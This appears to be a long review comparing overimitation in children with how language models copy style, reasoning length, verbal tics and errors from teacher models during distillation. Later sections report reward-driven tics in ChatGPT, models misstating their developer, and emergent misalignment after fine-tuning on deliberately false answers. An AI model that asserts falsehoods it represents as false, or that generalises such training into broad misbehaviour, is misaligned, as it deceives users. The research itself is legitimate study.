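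The inference again depends on $p(a \mid h)$. Suppose an infant thinks there is a 10% chance that the head matters. The infant expects a woman with free hands to use her head 90% of the time if it matters and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing the head touch then raises the infant's estimate to 50%. If her hands are occupied, the infant expects her to use her head 90% of the time either way, so the estimate stays at 10%.

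This reasoning is sensible, but it is much less certain that 14-month-olds use it. Király and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original study, point out that the original explanation is almost impossible to falsify, because both copying and not copying count as rational under it.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, argued for a simpler explanation, that a woman wrapped in a blanket looks strange and distracts infants from what she does with her head. They first repeated the original result, with 10 of 14 infants copying her when her hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. In a new group, the woman wrapped herself in the blanket before a five-minute warm-up game, so the infants could get used to it. Her hands were still occupied when she lit the lamp, but 11 of 15 infants copied her.

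That is a serious problem for rational imitation, which predicts little copying in the new group. A possible reply is that infants may have seen the head touch as part of the earlier game, in which she kicked a ball because she couldn't use her hands. The direct test of distraction gave a weaker result. When Beisert and colleagues put red smiley faces on the table beside a woman with free hands, 8 of 15 infants copied her, compared with 10 of 14 without the faces, and the difference wasn't significant.

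Another group, led by Paulus, proposed that infants copy movements that match their own. Infants put their hands on the table for support when they lean forward, as the woman did when her hands were free. But this doesn't explain why infants copied her in the warm-up experiment, where her hands were under the blanket.

Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, didn't find the original effect. In two studies with 63 infants in total, half of the infants in one and 42% in the other copied the head touch, and whether the experimenter's hands were visible or covered made no significant difference. The experimenters didn't pretend to be cold, so the infants may have had less reason to think the blanket explained the head touch. But an effect that depends on the experimenter pretending to be cold is not very robust.

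### Eye contact and other teaching signals

Király and colleagues now think that infants copy the odd action because the adult seems to be communicating something to them. In their first experiment, with 69 infants, the woman lit the lamp with her head. She either called the infant by name and made eye contact, or didn't look at the infant. Infants copied her more when her hands were free, but only if she had communicated with them. The groups also differed in that the woman was closer to the infants she communicated with and stayed in the room only for their turns.

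A second experiment, with 45 infants, dealt with part of this problem. The woman always communicated and her hands were always free. A week later, infants copied about as often when she was absent as when she was present, so they weren't copying just to please her. They copied much less when her head stopped just short of the lamp and it didn't light up, so communication wasn't enough unless the action also achieved something.

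Even the infants who copied rarely reproduced the exact movement. Of the 28 who copied in the first experiment, only three touched the lamp with their forehead. Others used their mouth, nose or cheek, or just leaned in close. They seem to have learned that you light this lamp with your head, and then found their own way to do it. This is still a kind of emulation, but the goal is more specific than turning on the light.

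Studies that vary only the teaching signals have mixed results. The review *The development of social learning* describes several in which calling a child's name or making eye contact increased imitation. It also notes that such signals can show infants when to pay attention and where one action ends and the next begins. More copying after eye contact therefore doesn't prove that a child has reasoned about teaching.

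Tecwyn and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with 42 toddlers aged 18 to 30 months. An adult performed two actions to get a sticker out of a puzzle box, though only the second was necessary. Depending on the toddler, she looked at a clipboard while doing this, looked at the box but ignored the child, or made eye contact and said "look!" The first action was sometimes on the same box and sometimes on a separate one, where it was less likely to have any effect.

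The toddlers copied the first action more when it was on the same box, but the adult's behaviour made no significant difference. They included the first action in only 12% of their successful attempts, so there was little copying for any signal to reduce. On the same task, children aged three to five copied both actions 67% of the time. After a teaching demonstration, these older children copied the first action even when it was on a separate box, but were less likely to if the adult had ignored them. Reasoning about a teacher's choices may therefore develop only around age three or four, perhaps as children get better at understanding what other people know.

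In the experiment with older children, Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues (2025) tested 39 children and 21 capuchin monkeys, as reported in *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*. In both species, copying depended on how plausible the first action was as a cause and on the demonstrator's communicative signals. After comparing the results with Bayesian models, the researchers suggest that children may be unique in interpreting the signals as teaching. The monkeys' response to the signals is a reason for caution, because a signal can change what an animal copies without any inference about why the demonstrator chose an action.

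Wang and Meltzoff (2020), in *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children*, found that four-year-olds did not copy an experimenter significantly more when she smiled, made eye contact and spoke warmly. The study had 210 children in the Chinese city of Xuzhou. The experimenter performed three unnecessary actions on each of four objects, such as stroking a doorbell with a make-up brush before ringing it. Children who hadn't handled the objects beforehand copied an average of 10.3 of the 12 actions when she gave these signals and 9.4 when she didn't. Prior play with the objects significantly reduced copying, to averages of 9.0 with the signals and 8.9 without them. Children who saw no demonstration performed an average of 4.7 of the actions.

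Wang and Meltzoff suggest that Chinese children may not expect this kind of encouragement from adults, but they didn't test Western children for comparison. Alternatively, the neutral experimenter may still have seemed to be teaching, because she too told the children that she would go first and then they would have a turn.

What the adult claims to know may matter more. In the 2011 experiments by Buchsbaum and colleagues, both the teacher and the uncertain adult talked to the child throughout, and the main difference was whether the adult said she knew how the toy worked. In the model, a demonstrator's knowledge affects which actions she would choose, while a smile matters only if the child takes it as a sign of knowledge or helpfulness. That could explain why the 2011 study found an effect and the Chinese study didn't, but showing it would require an experiment that varied claimed knowledge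 and smiling separately.

### When some adults leave the step out

The children in the 2011 study never saw anyone try BC by itself. If they had, and the toy had played, they would have known that A was unnecessary. In *Selective copying of the majority suggests children are broadly ‘optimal-’ rather than ‘over-’ imitators*, Evans, Laland and colleagues (2018) gave children this more direct evidence and varied how many adults provided it.

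Researchers tested 252 children aged four to six at British science centres. The task was to get a sticker out of a mostly transparent box by moving a capsule to a sliding door. Children watched a video of four women doing this one after another, and some of the women first slid the door open and shut twice for no reason. On their first attempt, 86% of the children copied this useless step if all four women had done it, 41% if three had and 14% if only one had. Of the children who saw no video, 16% did it.

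A single adult who skipped the step cut copying by more than half. When the women instead disagreed about which of two equally good tools to use, 76% of the children followed the majority. Children were generally willing to follow a majority, but much less so when it was wasting effort. The number of demonstrations can't explain this, because the woman in the minority performed her method three times while the others performed theirs once each.

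Evans and colleagues argue that the results count against a purely causal explanation of overimitation. One success without the useless step shows that it is unnecessary, so the number of adults who perform it should no longer matter. But children were more likely to copy three adults than one, which suggests some social pressure. However, a child who wasn't sure what the dissenting woman had done might also have relied on the majority. Children in the three-to-one group also tended to copy whichever method they had seen first.

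Children were also more likely to keep copying the useless step when all four women had performed it. In that case, 70% of the children performed it on all three of their own attempts, compared with 21% when only three of the women had. Age mattered only when the women differed, and older children were then less likely to copy the step at first. Earlier studies that found more overimitation in older children usually showed them only one way to do the task. Older children may be more inclined to follow a method that everyone seems to use, and also quicker to abandon it once they see someone do the task another way.

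*Do Children Copy an Expert or a Majority* tested whether 80 children would copy a competent individual or a majority who used a different method. Some children preferred the expert and others preferred the majority, and individual children were significantly consistent across two tests. An average rate of copying can therefore hide the fact that some children respond to the same evidence in opposite ways.

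## Copying of style, length and verbal tics

Researchers compare how often a student model and its teacher use lists and favourite words, and how long their answers are. This is similar to how an experimenter can count how often a child taps a lid for no reason.

### Early studies, 2023 and 2024

The first detailed work of this kind is dated because it used models far weaker than today's, but its distinction between a teacher model's style and ability still matters.

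In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested a popular shortcut for matching ChatGPT's quality, fine-tuning a small open model on ChatGPT's answers. They collected conversations that users had posted online, along with other public ChatGPT answers, and fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the imitation models with ChatGPT in a blind test on 255 new prompts. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

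The imitators did much worse on tests of knowledge. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The same training made the model's style much more like ChatGPT's:

| Measure of similarity to a ChatGPT answer | Before training | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
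|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The last column compares ChatGPT with itself, so it shows roughly the highest score an imitator could get. Imitators had fully adopted the authoritative tone after 20 million tokens. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitator both explained a machine learning technique with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the imitator's explanation was wrong throughout, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

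When Gudibande and colleagues instead used 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers that resembled Natural Questions, the larger model's score rose from 20 to 27, which suggests that students can copy more than style. They also suspected that conversational training data was a poor fit for the benchmarks. Natural Questions is scored by exact match, so a chatty answer could be marked wrong even if it contained the right fact. Some of the apparent loss of knowledge may therefore have come from copying a conversational style.

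A year later, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) named this behaviour "pattern copying" in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*. Their term covers tone imitation, where a model uses words from the training answers, and style imitation, where it copies broader traits such as length and structure. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added ones.

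To see what each method changed, the researchers gave the fine-tuned model's answer back to the original model and checked how highly the original model ranked each token. They called a token "shifted" if it wasn't in the original model's top three. With LoRA, the shifted tokens were mostly style words such as "typically" and openers such as "However". Full fine-tuning shifted all kinds of words, and 81.2% of the words that began with a shifted token also appeared in the training data, compared with 66.7% of those that began with the original model's second or third choice. Many ordinary words would appear somewhere in 52,000 training answers anyway, so the difference between the two percentages is better evidence of borrowing than either percentage alone.

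Ghosh and colleagues also studied length, using LIMA, a dataset of about a thousand answers that they describe as long, expert contributions to online forums. A Llama 2 model that they fine-tuned on these wrote long answers too, even on subjects where it had little knowledge, and it often filled the space with invented facts. They then had GPT-4 shorten the training answers. A model trained on the short versions invented less and scored higher for factuality and helpfulness, though its answers had less depth. On subjects where the model did have knowledge, the long style could produce fuller answers that were still accurate, and human judges preferred those.

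### The best teacher and the weakest student

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) repeats the comparison between manner and ability with much stronger models. The student was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. The researchers gave three teachers the same questions about long documents and trained a separate copy of the student on each teacher's responses, including the reasoning trace that the teacher wrote before each answer. The test was CL-bench, which has 1,899 tasks that require a model to learn from a document. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every requirement listed for the task.

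| Teacher | Teacher's score (%) | Student's score (%) | Teacher's reasoning (median tokens) | Student's reasoning (median tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 2,821 | 2,936 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 3,764 | 4,109 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| None (student before training) | | 13.7 | | 3,026 |

Moonshot's Kimi-K3 was the strongest teacher but had the weakest student. The length of each of the three students' reasoning was within 10% of its teacher's. The researchers think Kimi-K3's student did worst because it learned to write traces about as short as its teacher's without learning to do as much in them.

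One example is a task in which the model plays Mervin, a grumpy neighbour helping someone install a doorbell. The instructions tell Mervin to refuse personal conversation gruffly. The user has lost a screw and asks whether Mervin has one at his house. Kimi-K3's student wrote 155 tokens of reasoning, dealt only with the practical half of the question and failed. Qwen3.8's student wrote 408 tokens, went through the rules one by one, checked whether the question was personal and passed. Both teachers had passed the task.

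The results support a weaker claim than that Kimi-K3's student learned form without function. That student improved from 13.7 to 19.7, so it learned something useful. It finished 0.1 points behind GLM-5.2's student, or about two tasks out of 1,899, so the gap to explain is between those two students and Qwen3.8's. Kimi-K3's student also reasoned at greater length than before training, and was brief only compared with Qwen3.8's student.

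The teachers also differed in much more than length. The most successful teacher came from the student's own model family, which may have made its reasoning easier to learn. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes how an unfamiliar style can hurt. The student departs slightly from the teacher's reasoning at each step, and over a long chain these departures add up until the student is in a situation its training never covered.

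A further experiment in *Learning to Learn from Context*, which kept the teacher the same, gives better evidence about length. The researchers trained Qwen3.8's student further with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers for each requirement they met. Its score rose from 22.8 to 24.6, and its median reasoning length rose to 10,481 tokens. When they added a penalty for long reasoning, the length fell to 4,012 tokens and the score to 20.9. So this student seemed to need the longer reasoning. But length alone wasn't enough to raise the score, because another version of the reward produced 14,398 tokens of reasoning and a score of only 22.8.

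Reinforcement learning also nearly closed the gap between students, so a poor result from copying a teacher isn't necessarily permanent. GLM-5.2's student reached 24.5 after the same extra training, although it remained well behind on a related benchmark, CL-bench Life (9.1 against 13.8).

Students can also copy habits that made sense only in the teacher's circumstances. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) measures how often models backtrack, or stop to reconsider an earlier step. Before training, the student, Qwen3-8B, backtracked 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate was 0.23 in the 40,000 traces that Kimi K3 wrote as training data, and the student's rate fell to 0.27 after fine-tuning. Further rounds of training on the student's own output barely changed that rate.

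Kimi K3 may have backtracked so little because it could see the recorded product of each chemical reaction while it wrote. The researchers had also asked it for a concise trace with fixed headings, and they didn't test which mattered. If the visible answer was the reason, the student learned to reason like someone who already knows the answer. A child might notice that the demonstrator had been looking at the solution and allow for that, but the SFT loss is computed the same way whether or not the teacher could see the answer.

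### OpenAI's goblins

Verbal tics rarely serve a purpose, unlike reasoning length, which usually does. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". Frequency alone doesn't make something a tic, since a model answering questions about folklore should mention goblins often.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a model that mentioned goblins in answers on unrelated subjects. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen the words a few times. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't say how common the words were before the launch, so even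 the larger rise may have started from a very low rate.

Mentions of the creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. This personality, "Nerdy", had a system prompt instructing the model to be a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

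The prompt's request for playful language explains some of this, but not why mentions of goblins kept increasing from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the reinforcement learning it had used to teach the personality, which rewarded suitably nerdy answers. It compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward was higher for answers with those words.

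The model already mentioned goblins occasionally, and training made it do so more often by rewarding those mentions. At this stage, the tic came from the reward rather than from copying demonstrations.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit spread to answers without it. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though from a lower starting point without it.

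OpenAI later reused its models' answers as demonstrations for SFT. According to OpenAI, the reward produced more goblins, some of the answers containing them became training examples, and those examples made the next model more likely to write about goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had.

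OpenAI found that goblins were concentrated in Nerdy answers, that the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned them, that mentions rose in parallel with and without the prompt, and that the SFT data contained creature words. It inferred that the reward caused the rise and that SFT reinforced it. The inference about the reward is fairly strong, because the habit grew during training with that reward and was most common where the reward applied. The inference about SFT is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't report comparing models trained with and without the goblin examples. We therefore don't know how much those examples added.

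The repairs can't settle this either, because OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. If later models mention fewer goblins, either change could be responsible. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and for that model OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant. Such an instruction can hide a habit without changing what the model has learned.

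A cleaner test would start from demonstrations alone, and *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a suitable dataset. Its creators told a small model to be nerdy and to include a goblin in every answer, then kept only the answers that did. One answer to a question about the time in Perth mentions "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". Every example contains the tic, as with the support answers that all end in "Cheers", so a student model trained on them should learn it. Goblins presumably appeared in only a small share of OpenAI's SFT examples, which makes their effect much harder to predict.

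### Can we identify a teacher from its student?

Many developers forbid other companies to train on their models' output, so they want to know whether a student model's style reveals its teacher, the model whose output it was trained on. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small early model, on the output of five larger models. They found that measuring the similarity between a student's text and each teacher's was, alone, almost useless for identifying the right teacher.

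Grammar was more helpful for identifying the teacher. Wadhwa and colleagues labelled each word with its part of speech and looked for common four-word patterns, such as a determiner, an adjective, a noun and a preposition ("the main cause of"). A simple classifier that used these patterns named the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, when guessing would have been right 20% of the time. A classifier that used the words instead scored 44% to 68%. The student seems to have picked up its teacher's sentence structures as well as its vocabulary, though not distinctively enough to identify the teacher reliably.

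Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, did much better by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They took text from each candidate teacher and calculated

$$\text{score} = \ell_{\text{earlier}} - \ell_{\text{student}}$$

where $\ell$ is the model's average surprise per token on that text. A high score means that the student has become much better at predicting this teacher.

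The subtraction matters because some text is easy for any model to predict. Suppose teacher A's text has an average surprise of 1.2 for the earlier version and 0.7 for the student, while teacher B's has 0.6 and 0.5. The student predicts B's text better, but its average surprise fell by 0.5 on A's text and only 0.1 on B's, so A is more likely to be the teacher.

This method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues tested. In a further experiment, it worked after a student had trained on just 32 examples. It also identified the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of seven publicly available models. But when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method got none of the seven right. A teacher's traces seem to lie mostly in how it reasons. Accuracy also fell to 50% when an unusual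 prompt had changed the teacher's style, so the traces depend on the teacher's instructions too.

This score measures anything that makes a teacher's text more predictable, including its content. Another of the paper's findings is more clearly about incidental features. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use an unusually large number of characters outside the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Four students that Rawat and colleagues trained on o1's output showed this tendency more strongly than any of the comparison models.

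Today's best models can often recognise another model's style with no special method. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and asked other models to name the company behind each text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for 35% of the rest.

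Many of its mistakes followed a pattern. It recognised 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot's, but none of those by the later Kimi K3. Fable 5.2 and two other strong detectors identified Anthropic's Claude as the source of at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and by GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Anthropic has named both Moonshot and Zhipu in its reports of distillation from Claude.

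A detector with no data on a new model may just default to a familiar company, even if the model hasn't copied Claude. Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the cases in which detectors attributed open models' texts to Claude. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 seem to be exceptions, because the detectors cited specific habits, such as dry wit, that they also found in Claude's writing. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift toward Claude. These findings make a real resemblance likely, but they don't show what caused it. A model could also pick up Claude's habits from the large amount of Claude's writing now online.

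*Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models claimed a developer other than their real one, most often OpenAI. Distillation could easily cause this, because a student trained to predict an OpenAI model's text would learn to write "I was made by OpenAI" even though the sentence is no longer true when the student repeats it.

These slips are poor evidence about any particular model, though. Some of the 11 named several developers, and Baidu's ERNIE attributed itself to "OpenCore AI", which doesn't look like the name of a teacher. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) uses such slips to estimate how heavily a model relied on distillation, but warns that a model may also make up an identity.

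### When is style incidental?

Some features that look like style are ones a developer wants. As Gudibande and colleagues' models became more like ChatGPT, they also produced less toxic text, because they had copied its way of declining certain requests.

The form of a reasoning trace can be useful even when its conclusion is wrong. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares student models trained on traces with correct final answers to those trained on traces with incorrect ones. The second group remained competitive on reasoning tests. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from something other than the final answers, perhaps from habits such as breaking a problem into steps. But a trace with a wrong answer can still contain many correct steps, so the experiment doesn't completely separate form from content.

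To test whether a feature of the demonstrations is incidental, we would ideally change only that feature and see whether the student got worse at the task. In practice, it is difficult to change one feature without changing others. When GPT-4 shortened the LIMA answers, it left out some information, so the content changed along with the length. *TraceForge* (2026) tests whether a student learns more from reasoning written in the style of its own model family, with the teacher's answer held fixed. It acknowledges that its comparisons don't isolate style from every other difference in how the researchers produced the data.

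Whether a feature is incidental can depend on which model is copying it, so even a perfect experiment would give an answer for one student only. Kimi-K3 could manage with short reasoning, but its student apparently couldn't. Long answers suited the Llama model on subjects it knew but led it to invent facts on others. This differs from the puzzle box, where tapping the lid is useless whichever child does it.

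## Copying of errors and accidental correlations

Long answers may suit one student model and harm another, but a wrong delivery time is a mistake in any model's answer. Whether a student copies such mistakes from its demonstrations depends more on whether they follow a pattern than on how many there are.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose refunds take five days and many of the support answers state the refund time. The employee is careless and gives the wrong figure 20% of the time, choosing three, four, six or seven days equally often. A model that fits these answers perfectly assigns "five" a probability of 0.8 and each wrong figure 0.05. It makes mistakes as often as the employee if it samples from these probabilities, but makes none if it always picks the most likely figure.

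A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, covers the range between these two cases. It raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $\tau = 0.5$, the probability of "five" becomes $0.64 / (0.64 + 4 \times 0.0025)$, or about 98.5%.

Now suppose the employee is careful but wrongly believes that refunds to Ireland take ten days, and that 20% of the questions come from Ireland. The overall error rate is still 20%. But every question from Ireland in the training data has the answer "ten", so the model learns this as the rule for Ireland, and lowering the temperature doesn't correct the error.

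A model can learn the correct answer even when most of the answers it sees are wrong, if the errors are random. If 60% of the answers are wrong but are spread evenly over ten figures, each wrong figure makes up 6% of the answers and the right one makes up 40%. However, the model has to see the same fact, or closely related ones, many times. If a fact appears once and the answer is wrong, there are no other answers to offset the error.

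In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that a model which perfectly fits a mixture of demonstrators can't outperform the best of them unless its temperature is lowered, provided they all answer the same range of questions. A low temperature acts like a majority vote, which can't remove a mistake that most of the demonstrators make. The researchers trained chess models on games between players below a rating limit. With limits of 1000 and 1300, the models reached about 1500 at a temperature near zero. With a limit of 1500, the model did no better than its data. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the games in that dataset were less varied, and they did find less variety in its common positions.

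Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, directly compared random errors with consistent ones, though in small models trained from scratch. Each mathematics problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The largest of the four main models had 86 million parameters. When the errors were random, the correct solution received 59.0% of the total probability this model assigned to the correct solution and every possible wrong one. When the errors followed one false rule, the share was 48.8%, or roughly even. When the models wrote their most likely answers, the one trained on random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and the one trained on consistent errors solved 35.5%.

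Most of the apparent preference for correct solutions arises because wrong answers are divided among different solutions. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution only with the one wrong solution in the training data, its share rose from 59.0% to 77.6%. The three smaller models showed no preference for the truth on the stricter measure.

### Teachers that rely on accidental correlations

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable student model trains on a weaker model's labels and often becomes more accurate than its teacher. According to the theoretical work reviewed in *Trust Functions* (2026), the student still inherits the teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data makes it possible to correct them.

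*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies teachers that rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data by accident. For example, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a model can learn to identify the bird from the water. This shortcut fails for waterbirds photographed on land, which are a minority group.

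Let $\eta_\ell$ be the minority's share of the teacher's training data and $\eta_u$ its share of the data that the teacher labels for the student. In the paper's mathematical model, a student with enough labels always beats its teacher if the two shares are equal. If they differ, it can fail even with unlimited labels. In the simplest case, the teacher and student represent the background in unrelated ways and half of the test examples come from the minority. The part of each model's error that comes from the correlation is then proportional to

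$$\text{teacher: } (0.5 - \eta_\ell)^2 \qquad \text{student: } (\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$$

If the minority makes up 40% of both datasets, the teacher's figure is 0.01 and the student's is 0. If it makes up only 10% of the student's data, the student's figure rises to 0.09, nine times the teacher's. The student in effect averages the teacher's answers over the student's own data, and the teacher is most reliable on a mixture like the one it learned from. The student makes fewer errors of other kinds, so it does worse than the teacher overall only if the two groups differ enough.

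Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with image classifiers on four datasets, training only the final layer of each model. When the teachers had learned from biased data, students trained on data with the same bias outperformed them on average. Balancing the students' data reduced this advantage. One likely reason is that the added minority images had labels from teachers that performed poorly on such images.

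Their remedy is to retrain the student on the examples where it is most confident, using a loss that reacts less to surprising labels:

$$L = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the student gives the teacher's label, and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss, $-\log p$. With $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.01$, the loss is 1.8 instead of 4.6, and the push towards the teacher's label is a tenth as strong. The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons on mismatched datasets. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4% to 12%, depending on the dataset. The method doesn't need labels showing which examples belong to the minority.

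### Corrupted reasoning traces

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) corrupted about 4,600 reasoning traces in various ways and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them to find out which parts of a trace a student model needs. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.7 |
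| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, solution kept | 49.5 |

The paper concludes that the structure of a trace matters much more than its content. But the drop from 62.0% to 2.7% shows that content matters too, and the arithmetic of random errors may explain why the drop is so sudden. A random replacement matches the original digit one time in ten. With 70% of digits replaced, the right digit therefore still appears 37% of the time and each wrong one 7%. With all of them replaced, every digit appears 10% of the time, so the right one is no more common than the others. Shuffling the steps, by contrast, removes the connection between each step and the one before it.

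A wrong final answer is also a poor measure of how much of a trace is wrong. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read ten traces with wrong answers from a Gemma model and found only minor problems in six. Of ten traces with correct answers from the same model, four had fundamentally flawed reasoning. This helps explain why a smaller Gemma student scored 19% on a mathematics test after training on the larger model's traces with wrong answers, but 17% after training on correct solutions written by people. The larger model's traces were also closer to what the student would have written. The student scored 23% after training on traces with correct answers.

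Chandra and colleagues then mixed in traces that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. The score fell from 23% to 18% when these traces made up a quarter of the data, to 14% when they made up half, and to 8% when they made up all of it. Correctness also mattered more on Countdown, a puzzle that requires an exact sequence of operations to reach a target number. The same student scored 36% on it after training on correct traces and 16% after wrong ones.

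Filtering out wrong answers can hurt performance if it discards too much data. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on all of the about 1,000 traces scored 50.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, while one trained on only the 421 traces with correct answers scored 43.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is two problems, and the unfiltered dataset was more than twice as large.

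Errors do more damage when later steps build on them. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, inserted six types of realistic error into solutions to school mathematics problems and recalculated the later steps to match. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. The accuracy of their one-billion-parameter model fell from 43.6% with clean data to an average of 13.8% when every example was corrupted. An error in the first equation reduced accuracy more than one in the last. Inserting an unrelated random number reduced it less than the other types of error, such as swapping multiplication and division, which would make sense if random errors partly cancel out.

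Misra and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers on clean problems. Accuracy returned to about 60% no matter how corrupt the earlier data had been. After SFT on only eight three-line examples with wrong sums, reinforcement learning brought the model to 69.3%, compared with 35.0% without SFT. The model seems to have needed the demonstrations mainly to learn the format. This was a small model on easy problems with checkable answers, so the recovery may not extend to errors that no reward can detect.

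Isolated facts have less structure to learn from. In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024), LLaMA-7B gave exactly the right answer 28.75% of the time after fine-tuning on true facts and 10.75% of the time after fine-tuning on facts with shuffled answers.

### Does a model copy errors it can recognise?

With the clear puzzle box, children could see the rod hit the barrier. The equivalent for a language model is a training answer that the model already rates as wrong. The SFT loss doesn't stop the model from learning such an answer, because it pushes hardest towards text to which the model assigns low probability. If a demonstration puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, the loss pushes a model harder towards Madrid the more strongly that model favours Paris.

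Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In one example, the mildest answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid and the most extreme put it "floating in the Gulf of Mexico". Before training, the model could tell the wrong answers from the right ones, most easily when they were very wrong. After training, its answers to new questions were about as wrong as the ones it had learned from. But when the researchers gave it a choice of answers, it still assigned more probability to the true one.

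So the model copied errors that it could still recognise, much as some children tapped the lid and then rated the tap as silly. The comparison is imperfect, because the training changed more than what the model wrote. After training on very wrong data, true answers were harder to separate from false ones using a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true.

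This training also caused emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as code that cheats its tests. The wrong answers in the training data had no harmful content, but the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was 4% after training on the mildest mathematics errors and over 60% after training on the worst.

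In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed one fact at a time. They generated the training answers by either telling a model to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false, or describing a world in which it was true. They removed these prompts before fine-tuning. For 11 of 12 facts, the answers based on an imagined world caused less misalignment than the answers from a model told to assert a falsehood. The more strongly the probe still favoured the true fact after training, the more misaligned the model tended to be. The researchers suggest that asserting something the model still represents as false causes the misalignment, but the two sets of answers also differed in wording, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

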